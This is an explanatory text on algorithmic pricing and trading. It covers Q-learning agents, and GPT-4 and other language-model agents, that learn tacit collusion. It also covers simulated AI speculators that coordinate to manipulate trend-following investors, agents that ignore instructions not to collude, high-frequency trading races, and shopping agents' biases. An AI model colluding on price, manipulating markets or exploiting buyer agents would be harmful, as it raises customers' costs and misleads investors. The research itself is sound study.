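A price war can deter undercutting without lasting forever. With δ at 0.95, one day of low prices costs the undercutter 0.95, slightly less than it gained, but two days cost about 1.85, more than the gain.

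Faster detection also makes undercutting less profitable. If the other station takes a week to notice, the undercutter collects its extra 1 seven times before the price war begins, but the gain is tiny if software notices within the hour. More sellers make tacit collusion harder, because an undercutter takes customers from all the others. In the model market that most of the experiments below use, the threshold for δ is about 0.4 with two sellers and 0.56 with four.

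This theory shows that high prices can last, but not how sellers who never talk would arrive at them. The same threat can support many different prices, and charging the competitive price every day is also stable.

### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is the trial-and-error method that some of the simulated investors used in the fund experiment. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face and a column for each price it might charge. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates the total profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards, with later profits counting for less. After each round, the agent updates one entry:

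new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the price the agent charged, π is the profit it earned, and *s*′ is the situation that followed. The last term uses the highest Q-value in the row for *s*′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest result changes the old estimate.

Suppose an entry is 5.00, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. The agent earns 0.30, and the best entry in the next row is 5.20. The new estimate is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24, so the entry rises to 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.24 = 5.036.

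The same formula can capture the threat of a price war, although nobody writes that threat into the program. A price cut may raise π today, but if it leads to a row in which every entry is low, the Q-value of cutting falls.

The agent also has to try prices that look bad, because it can't otherwise find out whether its estimates are wrong. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the agent picks a random price with probability e^(−βt) after *t* rounds. In their main version, with β at 0.000004, this probability starts at 100%, is still 67% after 100,000 rounds and falls below 2% after a million.

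### The experiment by Calvano and colleagues

Two Q-learning agents each sell one product that costs 1 to make. The products differ slightly, so the cheaper seller attracts more customers but not all of them, and some customers buy neither. When both sellers charge the competitive price, about 1.47, neither could earn more that round by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93.

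Each agent chooses from 15 prices, ranging from a little below the competitive price to a little above the monopoly price. Its memory holds only the two prices from the last round, so it can face 225 situations. Its table has 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation. The agents can't communicate, and they start with no information about demand.

The researchers measured the result with a profit index:

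Δ = (profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. In this market, the competitive profit is about 0.22 per seller per round and the monopoly profit is about 0.34, so a Δ of 0.85 means a profit of about 0.32.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which experimentation fades, with 1,000 simulated markets for each. The average Δ was between 70% and 90% throughout, and 85% in the main version.

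To find out why neither agent cut its price, the researchers let prices settle and then forced one agent to undercut the other for a single round. The other agent responded by cutting its price too. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the second agent dropped its price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The punishment made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

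After a small forced price cut, both agents lowered their prices even further in the next round before raising them again. The further drop makes sense as a punishment, and would not happen if prices were just drifting back to their resting point. The agents also set almost competitive prices when the researchers removed their memory, which makes punishment impossible, or made them give much less weight to future profits.

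Collusion weakened but didn't disappear under conditions that made it harder. Δ fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It was 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, and just under 60% when a seller entered and left the market at random.

#### Is the learning too slow to matter?

With settings in the middle of the range, the agents needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. If a round lasted five minutes, that would take about eight years, which is longer than any shop would let a program set random prices.

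A firm could train its agent in a simulation first, but the skill transfers poorly. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to slightly below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Slow learning is a strong objection to this method, but a much weaker one to software that is already trained when deployed.

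#### High prices without a threat

Prices can also stay high by mistake. If two agents stop experimenting while both charge 1.80, neither discovers that 1.60 would earn it more. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) lists several studies that support this objection. In some, too little experimentation produced prices that looked collusive. In another, by Asker and co-authors, whether prices became competitive depended on whether the agents also learned from what other prices would have earned.

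Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply to Asker and co-authors in *Algorithmic Collusion*, attributing the disagreement to how the programs explore. They maintain that agents that experiment at random learn real punishment strategies. The forced price cuts are good evidence for this, at least in the market they studied.

Customers pay the same whether algorithms set high prices by mistake or because rivals punish price cuts, but the remedies differ. If the high prices are a mistake, a seller with better software can undercut its rivals, so competition may solve the problem. If rivals punish price cuts, better software will learn to keep its price high.

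### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. German stations must report their prices to a public database, which helps researchers but also lets the software track every rival's prices.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in a shorter article with the same title. The team tracked how often each station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four patterns shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, most of them in mid-2017.

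Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. For example, a manager might buy it because a new rival has opened nearby. The researchers therefore predicted whether each station would adopt the software from the number of stations of the same brand that had, since a brand's head office may subsidise it for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station.

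Assad and colleagues found that adopting pricing algorithms raised fuel stations' margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov estimate that margins rose by roughly 15% on average, and by almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted, compared with small markets where none did. A margin is the difference between price and cost, so the percentage increase in price is smaller. If a station earns 8 cents a litre, a 15% rise in its margin adds 1.2 cents a litre.

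The comparison with monopolies is the most convincing part, because a station without competitors should also have gained if the software helped only by predicting demand better. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles punishment for undercutting, although ordinary price matching would produce the same pattern.

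The study can't show what the programs were doing, and the researchers say they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any software firm or petrol brand. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one vendor, a2i Systems. The result might therefore depend on rivals using the same program, or even on a program that handles data from several of them. Either would be a different problem from independent agents learning to keep prices high.

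### Language models as pricing agents

The objection about training time doesn't apply to language models, because they can set prices immediately. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 rounds, each agent received recent prices, its own recent sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself, then updated the notes and set a price. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, or say that the agent's rival was also software.

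The researchers compared two prompts, running each 21 times. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second encouraged the agent to try riskier options and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to much higher prices than the second, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. The second prompt only drew the agents' attention to undercutting. It gave them no new information, since agents given the first prompt also said, when asked, that lower prices usually sell more. A shopkeeper could easily write either prompt without thinking about competition.

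#### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues searched the plans in the agents' notes to test whether the agents held back from cutting prices for fear of retaliation. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% of these came from the first prompt.

A model's written reasoning may not explain its behavior, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They rewound each market to an early round and replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. That agent then chose substantially higher prices than it had with its own plan. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price change by moving their own prices in the same direction, and they did so more strongly under the first prompt.

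The test shows that a written worry about price wars can raise prices, but not how much of the original effect came from that worry. The 239 sentences were only about 0.3% of the 88,419 in the agents' plans, so the agents rarely expressed the worry in those words.

The researchers ran the original experiment in December 2023 and January 2024. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the results also hold for a more capable model, GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning, and when the two firms use different pricing algorithms.

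#### Dividing up a market

Sellers can also avoid competition by selling different goods. In an experiment by Lin and co-authors that Lee summarises, two firms run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 agents could each supply the same two goods, and each could make one of them more cheaply than its rival. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the good that its rival made more cheaply.

Some of this specialisation is efficient, because the cheaper producer makes more of each good. But if a firm leaves a market completely, customers lose the only competitor that could have kept the other firm's price down.

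A 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a similar market. Lee reports that pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, so a firm that adds this instruction to its prompt may have little effect on it. An outside enforcement mechanism did reduce collusion.

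### When the sellers use different models

Most experiments give every seller the same program, which should make it easier for sellers to anticipate each other. In an October 2026 working paper, Lee tested whether collusion depends on sellers using the same program. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, using cheap models from four companies with reasoning set to the minimum. The prompt mentioned neither undercutting nor coordination. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Each row of the table gives averages over the last 50 rounds of 20 runs.

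| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Δ | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

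The GPT result shows a weakness of the profit index: a negative Δ looks like fierce competition but can also result from prices that are too high. These sellers lost customers by charging more than a monopolist would, which left buyers worse off than successful collusion would have. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20.

Using different models did not reliably protect customers. On average, Δ was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most collusive market combined Gemini and Claude, while the market with one of each model was close to competitive. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none of the seven mixed markets differed significantly from what would be expected from the single-model results for its models, so Lee's conclusion that the effect depends on which models are combined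 is plausible but not established.

Opening prices explain part of the pattern. Every Gemini agent started at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell until they settled, except in four of the Gemini-only runs, where they stayed at 3.00 and each seller earned less than half its competitive profit.

The seller that keeps prices high earns less than its rivals. In mixed markets, DeepSeek agents earned more than Claude agents, which earned more than Gemini agents. Gemini's high prices let its rivals charge a few cents less and take more of the customers. A regulator trying to find which firm keeps prices high would therefore be wrong to start with the most profitable one.

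At least late in Lee's runs, the agents seem to have kept prices high because they missed a chance to profit by undercutting, not because they feared punishment. After round 30, Gemini agents reduced their price only 22% of the time when a rival newly undercut them, and Claude agents 18%. A seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 if its rivals had kept their prices unchanged. This is not collusion under the strict definition that many economists use, which requires a threat of punishment. The models were also small and did very little reasoning. The GPT-5.2 result suggests that stronger models won't simply compete the high prices away, but nobody has yet tested them in as many combinations.

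### Traders that hold back

Traders can collude by trading less. Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at 100 is worth 112, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by 1. For simplicity, assume they pay the final price for all their shares. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price reaches 108, and each earns 16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price stops at 106 and each earns 18,000. Either could earn 20,250 by buying 4,500 while the other holds back, so they face the same temptation as the petrol stations.

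People who sell to them receive 106 instead of 108. Everyone else sees a price further from the share's true value, so the market becomes a worse guide to which companies deserve investment.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets of this kind with speculators that use Q-learning. According to Fish and colleagues, the speculators sustained profits above the competitive level. Dou and co-authors describe two causes. When prices contain little random noise, an agent can tell that another has traded too aggressively and can punish it. When prices are very noisy, punishment is impractical, but aggressive trades sometimes lose heavily through bad luck, and the agents permanently stop making them, much as the Q-learning investors pulled out of healthy funds. Fish and colleagues add that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has voiced concern that AI algorithms might cooperate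 on their own to benefit a few sophisticated speculators at other investors' expense.

Slow learning is a weaker objection in financial markets, where millions of rounds can take place in days or even hours, as Calvano and colleagues point out. They add that their results don't carry over directly, because traders usually have less power over prices than shops do.

Dou and Goldstein have since studied agents that plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (13 October 2026) reports their finding that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, meaning people or programs that buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

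Planning would matter because buying an overpriced share can be profitable if others then push the price higher. Suppose several speculators buy a share that they know is fairly priced at 100. Their purchases push it to 103, trend-followers see the rise and push it to 108, and the speculators sell. The trend-followers then lose money when the price returns to 100. An agent that plans two steps ahead has a reason to pay 103 for the share, especially if it expects others to buy too, while an agent that considers only its next trade does not.

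A human trader who organised this scheme could face charges of market manipulation. If trading agents arrive at it on their own, their owners may have told them only to make a profit. So far, researchers have shown AI speculators doing this only in simulations.

### What competition law can reach

In most countries, competition law prohibits collusion only when firms have agreed to it. Two petrol stations that keep their prices high by watching each other generally don't break the law unless they also do something like telephone each other to fix a price. According to Clark and Ershov, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own therefore does nothing illegal in most jurisdictions, even if prices rise.

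This rule makes sense because courts can't easily tell a collusive price from one raised by high costs or demand, and it is hard to order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices. The gap it leaves didn't matter very much as long as tacit collusion was difficult for people.

Investigators can run a pricing program to show a court how it behaves, which they cannot do with a human seller. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's program and test it in a model of its market. They could artificially cut a rival's price, as in the experiment, and see whether the program starts a price war. Clark and Ershov discuss banning pricing rules that make collusion more likely and testing programs before they go into use. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, has suggested that if the evidence of harm grows, firms accused of anti-competitive conduct could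 have to prove that their algorithms did not contribute, and the law could be extended to outside developers.

These proposals are harder to apply to language models because there is no pricing rule in the code to ban, and an innocent change in the prompt can alter the result. The agents' notes can also be misleading evidence. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek agents described their prices as tacit collusion both when prices were high and when they were close to competitive. US officials have nevertheless warned firms not to blame the software. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Justice Department official Daniel Glad said in 2026, as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

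#### RealPage and the new state laws

The main US cases concern software that many competitors share. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords. According to Clark and Ershov, tenants filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 claiming that landlords used the program to coordinate higher rents. The Justice Department and several states sued in August 2024, alleging that landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and leases and that the program used this data to advise competing landlords.

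Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the software company as the hub and its contracts with the landlords as the spokes. Those contracts give a court an agreement to examine, which it would not have if the agents were learning independently. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents and train its models only on data at least a year old.

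Competitors' use of the same pricing software is not enough by itself to violate antitrust law. Customers of Las Vegas hotels brought a similar case over pricing software called Rainmaker, but in August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. The court held that the hotels' separate licences for the same software did not restrain trade.

New York and California restricted pricing algorithms in October 2025. New York barred landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices by analysing public or private data from several landlords. California's law, which covers all industries, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing a firm into following the algorithm's prices. It also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get such a case past its first stage.

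Both laws focus on software that competitors share. If four shops hired agents from four different companies and gave each only its own sales figures and its rivals' public prices, as in Lee's experiment, there would be no hub, no private data to pool and probably no agreement for a court to find.

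## Speed races between trading bots

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When public news makes someone's offer too cheap, the first program to accept it makes a profit, and one that arrives a few millionths of a second later gets nothing. Economists call this latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a computer's response arrives. To be first, trading firms pay for microwave links, specialised chips and space for their computers next to the exchange's own. Once rivals buy the same equipment, all the firms have higher costs and roughly the same chance of winning as before.

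### One race, step by step

Suppose a share is worth £100.00, and a market maker's program offers to buy one at £99.99 and sell one at £100.01. The 2p gap is the spread, and an investor who buys or sells effectively pays half of it, 1p, to trade. Four other firms have equally fast programs that look for stale quotes, which are offers that haven't been updated to reflect the latest news.

1. A related futures contract jumps in Chicago, and it is immediately obvious that the share is now worth £100.26.
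2. All five programs see the jump at the same moment. Four send orders to buy at £100.01, and the market maker's program sends a cancellation.
3. The exchange puts the five messages in a queue and handles the first one first.
4. If the cancellation is first, nobody trades. Otherwise, one of the four buys the share for 25p less than it is worth, and the market maker loses 25p.

Traders call this sniping. The market maker escapes only one time in five, so it loses an average of 20p per jump, or 80p in an hour with four jumps. If 100 investors trade in that hour and pay 1p each, it takes in £1 and keeps 20p. Each of the other firms also makes an average of 20p by winning a fifth of the races. No firm would gain by changing roles, so the spread stays at 2p. Without sniping or other costs, competition would push the spread close to zero.

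If one firm rents a faster link, it can win all four races and make £1 an hour instead of 20p, so the link is worth up to 80p an hour. The other firms win nothing until they rent one too. Once they all have, each firm is back to 20p an hour, minus the rent. They have a reason to keep upgrading until equipment costs use up the whole 20p. The prize doesn't shrink, because it depends on how far prices jump and not on how quickly the programs react.

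The snipers intend to profit from the market maker's stale quote. But none of them wants to spend the proceeds on cables or wants investors to face wider spreads, so those two losses are collective harms.

### Shorter races for the same prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim developed this theory in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) and compared it with prices from 2005 to 2011, looking at arbitrage between E-mini futures and the SPY fund.

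The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but its median profit hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. As the theory predicts, competition had made the races faster but no less profitable. In 2010 a company called Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round-trip time for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

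Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. The total for all such trades is hard to estimate because ordinary market data omit failed attempts to snipe or cancel, which don't change the order book. Without those attempts, the data don't show which trades came out of a race.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this problem with the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include the error messages it sends to traders who lose a race. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain the records. They contain about 2.2 billion messages on the shares of the 350 largest companies, from 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

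The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against or cancel offers in the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender couldn't have been reacting to the first. The longest gap allowed averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Coincidence can't explain that many, since messages arriving at random would come close enough together to count as a race fewer than four times a day. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the first losing one, but the exchange's computers happened to process it sooner. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the day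 for each share but accounted for 22% of trading volume.

The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. Total profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of 1%) of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of trading outside races. An investor who trades £10,000 of shares therefore pays around 50p. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that households saving for retirement needn't worry about this, but that it matters to large investors.

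The total depends heavily on how close together messages must be to count as a race.

| Time limit for a race | Share of volume in races | Race profits, basis points of all volume | Estimated cut in trading costs without races | Worldwide race profits, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| Main version (about 200) | 21% | 0.42 | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 | 42% | $8.4 billion |

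The worldwide figures apply London's rate to other countries' trading volumes, although those markets work differently. The figures also leave out futures, currencies and bonds. The same method gives about $7 billion for 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump more. These amounts are the winners' profits, not a measure of waste. Some of the money pays for equipment and engineers, as the theory predicts, and some may stay with the firms.

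The London data also qualify the idea that nobody gains a lasting lead. Six firms won 82% of the races, so a small group was well ahead of everyone else. But the lead within that group was much less secure. The three firms that won most often took 55% of races between them, and one of the three was also the first to fail in about two-thirds of races.

### Bidding for first place on a blockchain

Bots can pay for priority directly on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Ethereum, the largest blockchain that can also run programs, hosts exchanges that are themselves programs. Orders wait in public view until one of the computers adds them to the record in a batch called a block, which happened about every 15 seconds in 2019. The computers' operators, then called miners, chose the order of transactions within a block and usually put those with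 the highest fees first.

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) documents bots competing for those places. In one contest, a bot opened with a bid of 25.10 billionths of an ether (Ethereum's currency) per unit of computation. A rival bid 25.00 about 1.6 seconds later and raised its bid to 28.75 after another 31 milliseconds. The first bot then bid 28.81 within 55 milliseconds.

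Bots often raced to profit from somebody's mistake. In November 2018 a trader offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times the market rate, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. A bot bought the token from another trader and sold it to this one in a single transaction. If either trade had failed, the program would have cancelled both, so the bot risked little more than its transaction fee. Daian and colleagues found that trades with this kind of guaranteed gain had earned bots at least $6 million.

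Bots can also profit from ordinary orders. Suppose an exchange program holds 1,000 ether and 1,000,000 tokens and sets its price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. A customer who spends 10 ether would get about 9,901 tokens. If a bot sees the order waiting and spends 10 ether first, the customer gets only 9,707. The bot then sells its 9,901 tokens for 10.2 ether, a gain of 0.2 before fees. The bidding war among bots to trade ahead of the customer is a collective harm, but the customer's loss is not, because a single bot can cause it deliberately.

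A high bid is less wasteful than a new cable because it transfers money to the miner instead of using up labor and materials. But large fees create a different danger. If the normal reward for adding a block is 2 ether and the latest block contains 20 ether in bots' fees, a miner may earn more by replacing that block and collecting the 20 than by adding the next one. That could undo trades that everyone thought were final. Daian and colleagues concluded that the sums at stake in 2019 already made such attacks on Ethereum a realistic threat, which harms every user of the network.

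Most of this bidding has since moved out of public view. In early 2021 a research group called Flashbots opened a private channel through which bots sent sealed bids to miners. Losing bids cost nothing, whereas losing transactions in the public contest often took up block space and incurred a fee. In September 2022 Ethereum replaced its miners with validators, who deposit ether for the right to add blocks. Most validators now leave the ordering of transactions to specialist firms called builders. Bots bid to builders for places in a block, builders bid for the validator to choose their block, and the validator takes the highest offer. This process produced about nine in ten blocks in 2023, and by late 2024 two builders were assembling most of them. The new system wastes less, but bots still compete for the profit from trading first, and a few firms decide the order.

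LLM agents are too slow for London's races, but they could compete in the contests on Ethereum, because it now adds a block every 12 seconds. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes ready-made toolkits that give such agents a wallet and let them trade.

### Trading at set intervals

Budish and colleagues want exchanges to hold frequent batch auctions instead of processing orders one at a time. In each auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then finds the price at which supply meets demand and makes all the trades at that price. Orders that don't trade can wait for the next auction.

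This weakens the race in two ways. First, a lead of 10 microseconds helps only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which is 0.01% of the time. Otherwise, the market maker also has time to cancel. Second, if the market maker is too slow to cancel, the snipers have to outbid one another. In the earlier example, four programs want a share on offer at £100.01 and worth £100.26. One bids £100.10, another £100.20, and so on until the price is close to £100.26. The market maker sells for about what the share is worth and doesn't need to charge investors to cover losses from sniping.

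Ethereum shows why it matters that all trades in a batch get a single price. Its blocks also group orders at intervals, but the exchange programs carry out the trades within each block one after another, at different prices. Bots therefore still compete to trade first, but they bid for the position instead of racing for it.

The main objection is that fast traders are useful. They update their offers quickly, compete with one another to quote better prices, and keep prices in different markets in line. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that trading became much cheaper as computers replaced people. A rule that drove these firms away could widen spreads instead of narrowing them. Some in the industry also deny that latency arbitrage is widespread, including Bill Harts, who led a lobby group for high-frequency traders and called the idea a myth in 2016.

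Most of the fall in trading costs, however, came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. The benefits of replacing people with computers are therefore weak evidence for the value of making those computers a microsecond faster. In the London races, the six fastest firms did 80% of the sniping but supplied only 42% of the offers that were taken. Two of the six did a fair amount of both, and the other four took five times as much as they supplied. These figures cover only trading within races, so they don't show how much liquidity the same firms supply during the rest of the day.

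Market makers lost money on offers taken in races and made a modest profit on the others, whether or not they were among the fastest firms. Batch auctions would therefore help a fast firm that mainly quotes prices and hurt one that mainly snipes. Aquilina and colleagues' main estimate is that removing the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. They calculated this by dividing the 0.53 basis points by an average spread of just over 3 basis points, and did not observe an exchange making the change, so the estimate depends on market makers passing on all their savings.

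In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that batching should make small flash crashes less likely, because market makers who don't fear sniping can offer to trade larger amounts. They also argued that continuous trading is designed as if computers were infinitely fast, while batching gives them time to catch up. Batching would not stop market makers from withdrawing their offers in a real panic.

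Batching also has drawbacks. Someone who buys in one market and sells in another to limit their risk wants both trades to happen at once. If the first market trades continuously and the second holds auctions, the price can move while they wait for the next auction.

Exchanges earn their money from data and fast connections rather than from trading fees, and this affects their willingness to change how trading works, according to a talk by Budish that the investment firm a16z crypto summarises in *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*. An exchange that made speed worthless would undercut its own sales of fast connections.

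## Failures in marketplaces where AI agents buy, sell and bargain

In agentic commerce, AI agents search, negotiate or pay on behalf of people and firms. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that people would be able to buy products inside ChatGPT, and many retailers already use agents to answer customers' questions. When the buyer and seller both have agents, two language models can settle a sale without either owner seeing the conversation. Most of the evidence about these sales comes from simulated markets, but Anthropic has run one trial with real goods.

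### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Maya tells her agent to buy wireless headphones for no more than $100.

1. The agent searches. A shop or search service sends it a shortlist, which may leave out the best product, and the agent may favour whatever is at the top.
2. The agent asks several sellers for offers. Their agents reply at different speeds, and Maya's agent may accept the first reply before a better one arrives.
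3. The agents bargain. If Maya's agent reveals her limit of $100, the seller's agent has little reason to accept less.
4. The agent pays. It may exceed the limit, send money to a fake shop, or complete the purchase when Maya only wanted to see what was available.

Any of these mistakes gives Maya a bad deal. They become a collective problem when so many agents make the same mistake that sellers adapt to it. For example, if most agents always pick the product at the top of the page, sellers pay for that position and recover the cost by raising prices, including for people who do their own shopping.

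### Position, labels and price

A shopping agent usually chooses from a shortlist that another system drew up. According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), Google's AI Mode searches 50 billion listings before making a suggestion, and Amazon's assistant Rufus retrieves products, then reasons about them.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested how AI agents choose products. They built a mock online shop whose results page showed eight real Amazon products in two rows of four. The agent had to choose a good product for a typical person. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, from staplers to washing machines, by shuffling the positions and randomly changing prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels.

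They then estimated a score *U* for each product. The probability that an agent chooses product *j* is

e^(*U*ⱼ) ÷ (the sum of e^*U* over all eight products)

A change that adds β to a product's score multiplies its odds by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top adds 1.224, which multiplies its odds by 3.4. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the move raises them to 3.4 to 9, or a 27% chance. The table applies this calculation to other changes.

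| Change to a product that the agent chooses 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Shop adds an "Overall Pick" label | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Average rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Seller cuts the price by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Shop adds a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

When Claude or GPT-4.1 does the shopping, a seller gains far more from having its product in the top row than from cutting the price by 10%. The shop controls both the rows and the "Overall Pick" label, so shopping agents could give it more power over sellers. The "Sponsored" label costs a product some sales, but a seller who pays for a place in the top row may still gain overall.

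GPT-4.1 strongly favoured products in the first column, Claude those in the middle two, and Gemini those in the two on the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and they still preferred certain positions when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

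#### Sales concentrated on a few products

Claude chose one Fitbit model in 45% of trials with fitness watches, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose it in about 25%. Some stapler brands got no sales. In a later version of their paper, Allouah and colleagues reported that agents often concentrated demand on a few products and ignored others entirely, but that these preferences were unstable.

If brands that agents never choose leave the market, everyone will have fewer staplers to choose from, even though each customer who received a popular stapler had no reason to complain. This experiment probably overstates the danger, because the agents knew nothing about their customers and had to guess what a typical person would like. Someone who wants a left-handed stapler would tell the agent. But many people will just ask for a good stapler, and the model's default choice will then determine which brand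 gets the sale.

A model update can also move sales between products although neither the products nor the customers have changed. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A seller could lose a large part of its orders overnight and have no idea why. (Herding, covered earlier, explains why sudden switches by many customers are expensive for suppliers.)

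### Descriptions written for agents

Allouah and colleagues also tested whether sellers could exploit these preferences. They gave a second AI agent one product's details and the sales of all eight products, then asked it to rewrite that product's description without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini.

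The effects varied widely around the averages. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 percentage points. The mousepad itself was no better than before, so the gain came entirely from other sellers.

Rewriting a listing can help customers if the new version mentions a useful feature that the old one left out. But if all eight sellers hire agents to rewrite their listings every week, they may end up like the shops that overbooked delivery slots, with higher costs and roughly the same shares as before. Allouah and colleagues tested only one rewrite at a time, so they don't know whether the effects would grow or shrink when rivals respond.

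Sellers can also change how they present their prices. One shop might charge $60 for headphones, while another splits the same $60 into $45 for the headphones, $9 for delivery and $6 for handling. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) studies a language model that buys from one of two sellers when the same charges can be presented in different ways. An agent that adds up fees correctly protects its own customer and gives sellers less reason to hide them. If many agents misjudge the total, complicated fees become profitable, and even customers with careful agents may find fewer simple offers.

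### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. The agents handled the whole process, from searching and sending messages to receiving offers and paying. In the larger version, 100 customers looked for Mexican food or building contractors among 300 businesses. Customers' agents did not know at the start which businesses could meet a request or what they would charge, and businesses' agents did not know the customers' budgets.

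A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement. The customer's gain was

*V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is the value of a suitable order, *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If the items usually cost $20, a suitable meal for $18 gives a gain of $22. The same meal from a restaurant without the outdoor seating that the customer asked for gives a loss of $18.

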